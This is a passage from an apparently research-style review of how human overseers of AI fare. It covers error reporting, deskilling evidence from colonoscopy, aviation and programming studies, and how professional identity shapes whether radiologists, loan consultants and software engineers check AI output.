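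This applies best to errors that the overseer catches in time. Someone who reports a wrong diagnosis before acting on it looks careful, but someone who reports it after signing for the repair has to admit to having accepted it. AI could therefore increase reports of near misses without increasing reports of errors that got past the overseer, which are often more serious. Reporting an AI's error may also still embarrass someone, such as the manager who bought the system.

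Automatic records could reveal some errors without anyone having to report them. Hobbs notes that flight recorders capture pilots' actions, while an engineer who struggles with a procedure at 3 a.m. in a remote hangar may be the only person who ever knows about it. A diagnostic program can record what it recommended and what the technician did instead. If technicians at several airports overrule the same recommendation, the company can investigate.

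A log of disagreements between technicians and the program would not show who was right, and it would miss every error that the technicians accepted. It could also discourage disagreement if the company asks technicians to explain each time they overrule the program, because agreeing would be easier. Whether technicians see the log as a safety record or as surveillance would depend largely on whether the company has used earlier records to punish people.

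AI can also make it easier to report problems unrelated to AI. Snyder gave the example of a flight attendant who tells the captain about a broken screen just before landing, but the captain hurries off to another flight and nobody writes it in the logbook. Software that listened to such conversations could draft the entry. An opinion article in MedCity News argues that hospital staff report more incidents when AI saves them the paperwork, but offers no data. In Lam and Chan's survey, only two of the 38 who had kept quiet blamed a lack of time, so faster forms would probably have made little difference at those companies.

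More reports also create more work for whoever has to read them. Some organisations use AI to help, but the Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns that AI's inaccuracies and biases can lead to poor safety recommendations. Organisations also need to act on the reports. In Lam and Chan's study, 36 of the 62 technicians did not expect senior managers to act on reports of unsafe practices, and a faster way to file reports would not have given those technicians a reason to submit them.

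## Deskilling: losing the ability to judge the work

Overseers can report only the errors they recognise, and recognising them takes skill. Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during training. *Ontological deskilling*, a July 2026 paper about medicine, summarises the usual explanation, which is that doctors who delegate a task lose the repetition that keeps a skill strong, and trainees lose the practice and correction that would have built it.

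Deskilling differs from a lapse of attention. Suppose a radiologist searches mammograms less carefully while software marks suspicious areas. If the radiologist searches carefully again once the software is off, and finds as many tumours as before using it, the skill is intact. A deskilled radiologist would find fewer even when searching just as hard. Habits make the two harder to tell apart, because someone used to waiting for marks may keep waiting for a while after the software is turned off. To separate these cases, researchers need to test people before they use AI, immediately after they stop, and again after some unaided practice.

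### Why an overseer needs the skill

Checking work often takes less skill than doing it, but it still takes some. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) separate the coding skills overseers need from those they may be able to give up. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more code. But an overseer still has to read code to know what it does, debug it to find out why it fails, and understand the underlying concepts to judge whether the design makes sense.

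People may also have to take over when the AI is unavailable. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon gives the example of a hospital that loses its AI in a cyberattack. Doctors who had come to depend on the AI might then do worse than they did before they had it.

Trainees are a particular concern. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for staff who perform ultrasound scans, warns that people who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to tell when the AI is wrong. It acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession.

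### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after the examination. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal Endoscopy, suggests this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

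Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. They compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place so that doctors could get used to it.

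The unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4% (a difference of 6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Only four of the 19 doctors improved their rate. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

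The harm to patients is uncertain. After AI arrived, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), and they found eight cancers, compared with six before. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains that cancers and large growths are much easier to see than small ones. A missed small adenoma could still become a cancer years later, but a six-month study could not detect that.

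The fall was uneven. At the centre with the highest starting rate, detection dropped by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the larger falls may be explained by regression to the mean, the tendency for people to do less well after an unusually good few months. This is a weaker explanation for the overall drop, because nothing suggests that the researchers chose these centres for doing unusually well that autumn.

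### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired.

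That may overstate the increase in workload, since the extra patients partly replaced screening patients whom the study did not count. But patients from a waiting list may differ from those seen in the autumn. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by whether patients were 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of patients had come for the examination. Adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, so the recorded differences between patients do not explain the fall in detection, though unrecorded differences could.

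Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, criticises the paper for not making clear whether patients were randomly assigned to be examined with AI. If they were, the winter patients examined with AI would be comparable with those examined without it, but neither group would necessarily be comparable with the autumn patients.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI. This was a higher rate than in the unaided examinations that winter but a lower one than before AI was introduced, although the second difference could be chance. If doctors had only got worse at working without AI, using it should have restored at least their old detection rate. Either they also searched less well when they used AI, or something else lowered detection both with and without it. A comparison with Polish centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to settle this,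 but the study did not include one.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Disuse also fits poorly as an explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the introduction period.

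Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may leave doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. These are changes in attention and motivation, not in the ability to recognise an adenoma. The researchers did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which Zhou considers an important omission. Shorter inspections would have suggested haste, whereas finding fewer adenomas in the same time would have been more consistent with a loss of skill.

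Several doctors wrote to the journal with other explanations. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used AI, and argued that doctors may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, called the change "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors who rely on software to spot growths practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This is possible, but the study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else.

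In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also repeated their suggestion that trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit. These trials usually compare examinations with and without AI, so the benefit would look larger than it is if using AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

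### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In June 2026, a Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) 5 mm or larger.

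| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain mostly because the mix of doctors changed. The three with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 examinations between them in the last period. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, or almost no change.

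Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. On this view the effect is real but wears off. The experienced group's last period came an average of about four months after the period with AI, which would have left time to recover.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, equivalent to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small growths, since they found as many advanced ones as before. AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while they had it. If they paid little attention to its marks, they were unlikely to become dependent on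 them.

Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection in a three-year Japanese study of more than 4,700 examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial about the study, reports that doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others neither improved nor declined. But the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some deskilling.

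The letter to Endoscopy points out that in the same study, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, but doctors would seldom miss that many cancers if they are as easy to see as Siddique says. More likely, the two groups of patients differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them, which would also weaken the study's reassuring result about deskilling.

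In an October 2026 review of the field, Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The cause of the one positive result is in doubt, and the two negative results could have missed an effect, so it remains unclear whether AI deskills experienced doctors.

### What airline pilots forgot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

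The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left their assigned course in only one of 48 cases.

The pilots did much worse at the mental part of flying. They mostly remembered how to work the equipment, but lost track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could tune in the beacon, but seven misplaced the point at which they should give up a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

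The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. The pilots found it easier to notice the problem than to judge it or act on it. An employer who tested only whether overseers notice faults would therefore miss much of what these pilots found hard.

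Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does, and lose them if they don't. But people who are easily distracted might make more errors however much they had practised.

The experiment also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much they had lost. They may never have had some of the skills. According to a NASA presentation, airlines train pilots on a single example of each kind of abnormal event, so pilots "never really acquired" general skills for handling such events. This would explain why pilots who had practised odd instrument readings in airline training handled the failures no better than those who had not.

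### Developers learning with AI

Never-skilling is easier to test than deskilling, because researchers can choose a skill that no participant has yet. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All could read instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

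The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010), according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which matters for oversight because finding faults is much of an overseer's job. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical developer with AI ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by solving these errors themselves. The errors often involved the concepts the quiz tested.

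Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
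| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who used AI to understand the work learned about as much as those who worked without it. Those who kept asking it to fix their code spent the longest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so curious or capable people may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

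The study also followed developers for only about an hour with an unfamiliar library, so it can't show how their skills would change over a career. They had no lasting need to learn Trio, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible. Someone who learned little the first time might learn it on the next project. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than this chat assistant did, since agents leave people less to do, but they did not test any.

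Evidence from longer periods of practice is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people develop elite skills, found that newer cohorts practised in a style consistent with AI assistance. Its tests suggest that the cohorts really differ, but do not show that AI caused the difference.

### When AI teaches

AI can also help people acquire skills. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study in which 12 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Average scores after training were 38 for studying alone, 52 for studying with diagnostic software and 54 for studying with an expert teacher. The software helped nearly as much as the teacher, but a study of 12 people cannot show that the two are equivalent.

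Results depend on the task and the amount of practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which medical students became better at identifying hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases. In another study, students who practised on only 15 chest X-rays did no better with AI than without it. The AI's help may also have been less useful in that study, because chest X-rays can show many problems and the AI was less accurate at finding them.

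Doing better with AI does not show that a trainee has learned anything. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but the improvement did not clearly last once they stopped using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five trials with 3,158 patients, found the same kind of benefit while doctors were using AI. It says the priority question for research is how using AI affects doctors' later work without it.

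*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at doctors' later work and reported better results among those who had trained with AI. But the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result.

Trainees probably learn more from software when they commit to an answer before seeing its answer. A resident who decides that a lump looks harmless and then sees that the software flagged it has a mistake to think about, while one who sees the software's answer first may never find out what they would have missed. None of these studies tested the order directly, but the developers' quiz scores fit the idea that people learn from working on a problem, with or without help.

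### How fast skills fade, and whether they return

The clearest evidence on timing comes from a 1971 study that involved no automation. As Casner and colleagues describe it, researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations declined significantly. Casner told Inside Science that people retain well-learned hand-eye skills, as with riding a bike, but have to stop and think to use cognitive skills.

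American flying rules reflect this difference. When Casner and colleagues wrote, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility, but lost the right to fly by instruments after six months.

Judging a diagnosis or a piece of code is largely mental work, so an overseer's skills belong mostly to the group that fades faster. But overseers don't stop altogether, as the pilots in 1971 did. A developer who reads an agent's code every day still practises reading, and may lose the ability to write code long before the ability to review it. Someone who approves code without reading it practises neither. Declining attention could therefore lead to deskilling over time, though the two are separate problems.

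Little is known about whether practice restores a skill lost to AI, because nobody has measured such a loss in a group of professionals and then tracked whether they recovered. The Norwegian doctors may have recovered through ordinary work, or they may never have lost any skill. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of mental skills, in flight or on computer-based simulators. The pilots' trouble with unfamiliar failures suggests that this practice has to include varied problems, not the same few each year.

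Regaining a lost skill should be easier than learning it for the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that he could relearn lists of nonsense syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he seemed to have forgotten them. If professional skills behave similarly, an experienced radiologist who has become rusty may need only some unaided practice. A radiologist who trained entirely with AI would have to learn the skill from the beginning, from a colleague who still had it.

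## Professional identity and the motive to oversee well

An overseer who can find a fault must also want to look for it. Part of that motive may come from professional identity, a person's sense of what their profession is for and what makes them good at it. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, define it through a professional's answers to the questions "Who am I?" and "What do I do?"

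Identity differs from job satisfaction, which is how much a person likes the work, and from status, which is how highly others regard it. A radiologist who signs AI-written reports might enjoy the shorter hours and keep the respect of colleagues, yet no longer feel like a radiologist. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) separate the loss of identity from the loss of satisfaction in their interviews at a Danish software company. One person said, "I did not go to university to do this", which is a complaint about identity. Another feared that the job would become boring because it would be mostly reviewing.

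### The argument from ownership

According to the argument that AI weakens the motive to oversee, people keep standards that take more effort than their employer rewards partly because they regard the work as theirs. If AI takes over the part of the work they identify with, they would come to care less about those standards.

In the earlier example, each review costs the developer $10 and catches 70% of errors, and 2% of changes contain an error. If each missed error costs the developer $200 in bonuses, a review saves them an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $200 = $2.80, so it isn't worth doing for the money alone. But if the developer would also pay $600 to avoid the shame of missing an error, a review is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $800 = $11.20. If agent-written code feels only half as much their own and the $600 falls to $300, a review is worth $7 and the developer stops reviewing. Pride can't be measured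 this exactly, but the example shows that identity matters most where the formal rewards are too small to justify the effort.

Some evidence suggests that people work harder for what they regard as theirs. Alami (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, quotes one engineer who considered code quality a personal matter and another who linked it to integrity. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), an experiment on personal goals, people felt less ownership of goals that a language model had written and were less committed to them. Those who felt more ownership were also more likely to act on their goals later. However, people may feel ownership of a goal and act on it because they already cared about it, and a personal goal is very different from a professional duty.

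People also keep standards for reasons other than ownership. Auditors and editors spend their careers checking other people's work. One of the Danish engineers said work would go a lot faster if they weren't responsible for the AI's code, which suggests that being responsible for it was enough to make them check it.

AI seems to be taking over work that many people identify with. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study in which 82% of professional developers spent less time writing code as their work moved towards verification. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI.

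But people often hand over the parts they care about least. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. Respondents estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Staff also said they kept design decisions for themselves, but design and planning rose from 1% to about 10% of the company's internal Claude Code use in six months.

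People who lose the part of their work they identified with may still care about the standard, because they can identify with the quality of the result instead of the act of making it. Huang (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers valued agents for speed but kept control of the design and implementation because they insisted on software quality. This directly challenges the argument, although experienced developers formed their standards before agents arrived, and the next generation may not.

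### Radiologists who questioned the AI and radiologists who ignored it

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. The AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most cases, and none of the tools gave reasons.

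| Diagnosis | Evidence the radiologist could examine | Workload | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Detailed CT scans with adjustable views, and earlier scans | High | Investigated it, and often changed their own opinion |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, health records and sometimes ultrasound | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it |
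| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Seven or eight cases a day, among 40 to 50 others | Looked at the same images again and kept their own opinion |

In one lung case, the AI marked three spots that the radiologist had not. He examined each, accepted two and rejected the third. Breast radiologists talked of "blowing off" the AI's marks. They had already searched the images closely themselves, so they weren't neglecting their patients, but a second opinion they barely considered had little chance of catching their mistakes. Nobody knows which department handled the AI better, because the hospital lacked full information on patients' outcomes.

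Identity cannot easily explain the difference, because finding cancer is central to both chest and breast radiologists' work, and attitudes to AI were similar in all three departments. Lebovitz and colleagues point instead to time pressure, how much other evidence the radiologists could examine, and whether the tool reduced their doubts. A manager might attribute the breast radiologists' dismissal of the AI to wounded pride, but having three minutes per patient would explain it just as well.

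These radiologists also still did the reading themselves, so the study can't show what happens when AI takes over the core of the job. The tools have improved since 2019, and Knowable Magazine describes AI that now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, even though the number of radiologists is growing.

### Loan consultants who lost the decision

At a large German bank, AI took over the core of the loan consultants' job. Consultants used to decide for themselves whether to lend to a customer and on what terms. The bank then introduced a system, which Strich and colleagues call CleverLoan, to decide on private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants now enter the customer's details, receive a decision within minutes and pass it on. They can't change the decision and don't know how the system reached it. Strich and colleagues interviewed 39 consultants in 2019, along with managers and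 staff of the company that supplied the system.

Experienced consultants had seen themselves as problem solvers, even "creative artists", but many now felt like data entry assistants. They turned to work the system didn't do, such as selling savings plans or spotting customers who might soon need money. They also stressed that they could advise people much better than the system or their new colleagues could.

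Some consultants falsified data. The system rejected recent arrivals to Germany but did not verify how long they had lived there, so a consultant could turn a rejection into an approval by changing one year to two. One consultant described outsmarting the system for a likeable customer as a perhaps subconscious way to regain "a certain capability". The supplier later added software to detect such changes, though it usually let isolated cases pass.

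These consultants still cared about the customer and about their own judgement, and they falsified forms to protect both. The bank had blamed high default rates on consultants' inconsistent and subjective decisions, so their judgement may not have been worth protecting. If the system was wrong to reject a customer, falsifying the form also hid the mistake from people who could have corrected it. A strong professional identity can therefore lead people to undermine a safeguard as well as to maintain one.

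Newer consultants, many of them former front-desk staff, had the opposite experience. CleverLoan gave them a respected job they would not previously have qualified for, and this strengthened their professional identity. Yet they were glad to leave responsibility to the system. One said that "you can't actually make mistakes" because the system decides. When a customer objected to a rejection, they could show the decision on the screen and end the discussion. Strich and colleagues warn that such employees may lack the knowledge to notice the system's errors.

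This is hard to reconcile with the argument from ownership, which predicts that people who feel more like professionals will take more care. The newer consultants identified with guiding customers through the process, which they could do well without questioning a decision. How much care people take seems to depend more on what they identify with than on how strongly they identify with the job.

The bank is an extreme case because nobody there could overrule the system and the consultants were hardly overseers. German labour law also often prevents employers from dismissing people or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. Consultants with less protection might have been more afraid to tamper with the data, or more willing to leave.

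### Doctors' fears of losing status or control

*Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians about a system called Sherlock. Participants read that it recommended treatments and agreed with leading cancer specialists 90% of the time. They then rated statements about threats to their recognition, such as losing expert status, and to their capabilities, such as having less control over decisions or less influence on patient care.

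The threat to capabilities and the threat to recognition were both associated with greater resistance to the system. When the researchers analysed them together, only the threat to capabilities predicted resistance directly. The threat to recognition worked indirectly, through participants' feeling that they were less competent or worthwhile. This supports the distinction between identity and status, because participants seemed to object more to losing the work than to losing the prestige.

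Some of that result may come from the wording of the questions. The survey counted the fear that doctors will have less control over medical decisions as a threat, and not wanting Sherlock to change how one makes decisions as resistance. A person who reports the first is almost bound to report the second. The participants also had little experience of such systems, so their answers show how they felt about an imagined colleague. A doctor who resists AI in a survey might check its advice carefully at work, ignore it, or get used to it within a month.

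Students felt more threatened than physicians did, perhaps because physicians trust skills that students have yet to develop. But results from other surveys are mixed, so experience does not reliably protect people from feeling threatened. In *Dual dimensions of artificial intelligence use among medical academia*, a 2025 national survey, medical staff agreed more than students did that AI devalues the profession. *Health Care Professionals' Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers*, a review, describes a Swiss survey in which students were more likely than radiologists to see AI as a threat to radiology, while radiologists worried about losing turf.

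There is less evidence about nurses. Strich and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which doctors and nurses felt that a new electronic records system threatened their identity, and adapted according to how much control they had over it. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, a French survey, covered 413 students and 1,212 health professionals, 232 of whom were nurses. Of the respondents who answered the questions on training and confidence, only 6.6% had received any training in AI, and 9.2% felt very confident using it. A nurse who accepts an AI system's warning without question may do so because they don't know how to question it, not because their professional identity has weakened.

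### Engineers who direct agents

The Danish company had about 1,200 employees and made software for public health, government and taxation, where failures can have legal or safety consequences. A year after the company began promoting AI, Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 of its staff, about half of them software engineers. All but two had worked in the industry for at least ten years.

The engineers responded to AI-written code mainly by checking it more. One read the output line by line because he remained answerable for it. Another planned to have Claude work out how to connect an app to two kinds of phone, which he didn't know how to do himself. This spared him stress, but he asked, "Can I stand behind it?" Others reviewed a colleague's code more closely when AI had written it. Some protected their professional identity in other ways, by regularly coding without AI or by coming to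 see their job as delivering software instead of writing it. Some resigned themselves to the change.

The company trusted its staff to act as gatekeepers, but it also rated their AI use on a five-level scale, with agents doing most of the work at the top level. The scale measured how much work people handed over, and catching errors earned them no credit. One manager reported that a developer had not written a line of code in a month. Several people felt that the company was pushing them up the scale, and one thought that colleagues were using AI out of fear.

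These accounts of careful checking warrant some caution. Alami and colleagues asked people how they avoided becoming complacent, a question that invites them to describe themselves as diligent. The director of the company's AI programme recruited the participants and knew who they were, although the researchers kept participants' names from everyone else at the company. The researchers did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

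Anthropic staff disagreed about what they had lost. One, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change the end of an era. Another had expected to feel scared or bored but found they enjoyed what the code achieved more than writing it. Some now described themselves as managers of AI agents, and one estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code.

More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and many described actively checking Claude's output. But Anthropic's usage records show that people stepped in less often over time. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. This may be because Claude needed less correction, and the records don't show how closely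 people read its code. The survey was also not anonymous, and the respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### When people withdraw and when they scrutinise

People whose professional identity is under threat may put less effort into the threatened work, or may scrutinise the AI more strictly to defend their profession's authority. Their response seems to depend heavily on whether they can change the outcome. The experienced loan consultants could not overrule CleverLoan, so they put their effort into selling other products or deceiving it. The Danish engineers, who could reject an agent's code, described checking it closely. This fits with many people in aircraft maintenance wanting to keep an override, and with the concern that people become defensive when they are blamed for things they cannot control.

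Control is probably not enough by itself. The breast radiologists could change the outcome but had little time to investigate, and the bone-age radiologists had little evidence to work with. Overseers also need to feel answerable, as the Danish engineers did and the newer loan consultants did not. But these groups differ in many ways, including their training and the laws that govern them, so comparing them can only suggest which conditions matter. No study has varied control, time and responsibility separately among people whose identity was under threat.

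Stricter scrutiny does not always improve oversight. Jussupow and colleagues warn that doctors who feel threatened may reject an AI system's advice as soon as it contradicts them. They would then lose good advice along with bad. The lung radiologists, by contrast, often changed their minds after investigating, which suggests they wanted the right answer and not just reasons to dismiss the AI's advice.

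### Building an identity around judgement

Professionals can come to identify with a different part of their work. Strich and colleagues summarise Andrew Nelson and Jennifer Irwin's 2014 study of librarians, whose specialised knowledge became less necessary when search engines arrived. The librarians at first disparaged internet search and set themselves apart from it. Over time they began to use it and redefined their profession around what it made possible. Strich and colleagues doubt that the loan consultants could do the same, because CleverLoan left them nothing to master, whereas the librarians could learn to use search engines well.

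Developers who direct agents are closer to the librarians. They can learn how to instruct an agent, where it tends to fail and when to stop it. One person at Anthropic expected learning to review AI's work meaningfully to take longer and require more specialisation. A developer who took pride in that skill would have a reason to check code they had not written.

A new professional identity may not include careful review, though. Someone who sees themselves as a manager of agents may take pride in how much the agents produce, and someone who cares about the product may be satisfied once it works. Either could let through a silent defect without feeling they had failed. It is also hard to take pride in reviewing when catching an error leaves nothing to show and colleagues regard reviewing as the dull part of the work.

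### Measuring feelings and conduct

Most of this research measures what people feel or say. Jussupow and colleagues measured attitudes, and the studies of the bank and the Danish company relied mainly on interviews. Lebovitz and colleagues observed behaviour but left identity to future research. *Optimized but Unowned* connects a feeling of ownership to later behaviour, but only for personal goals. None of these studies measured both how strongly overseers identified with their work and how many errors they caught.

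An experiment with developers who review agents' code could test whether people find more errors in work that feels like their own. Half of the developers would design a change themselves before an agent wrote it, and the others would receive a finished change built to the same design. The researchers would plant the same errors in both groups' changes, ask how far the work felt like the developer's own, and count the errors each person found. If ownership helps, the developers who designed the change should find more. But they would also understand it better, so the researchers would need to test everyone's knowledge of the design to separate the effect of understanding the code from the effect of caring about it.

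## Whether less vigilant humans make the combined system less safe

Patients and customers suffer from the errors that get past both the machine and the overseer. An overseer's catch rate, the share of errors he or she finds, is only one of three things that determine how many do:

escaped errors = number of changes × share that are faulty × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a software team writes 100 changes by hand, 10% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults. The team then adopts an AI agent. Only 4% of the changes are now faulty, but the reviewers relax and catch 30% of the faults. Later, because the agent is fast, the team makes three times as many changes.

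| | Changes | Faulty | Catch rate | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 100 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| With AI | 100 | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |
| With AI, at three times the volume | 300 | 12 | 30% | 8.4 |

At the original volume, fewer faults escape than when people wrote the code, even though the reviewers have become half as good at finding them. If the reviewers stopped checking, four faults would escape, the same number as when people wrote the code. The team's work is therefore safer than before, but it would be safer still if the reviewers had kept their old catch rate, because only 1.6 faults would have escaped.

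When the volume triples, each change is still less likely than before to contain an escaped fault (2.8% against 4%), but a customer whose product contains all 300 changes gets more escaped faults in total. The lower rate matters more in a hospital that uses AI to see three times as many patients, because each patient faces a lower risk.

### When a lower catch rate is reasonable

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that brings diminishing returns:

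catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

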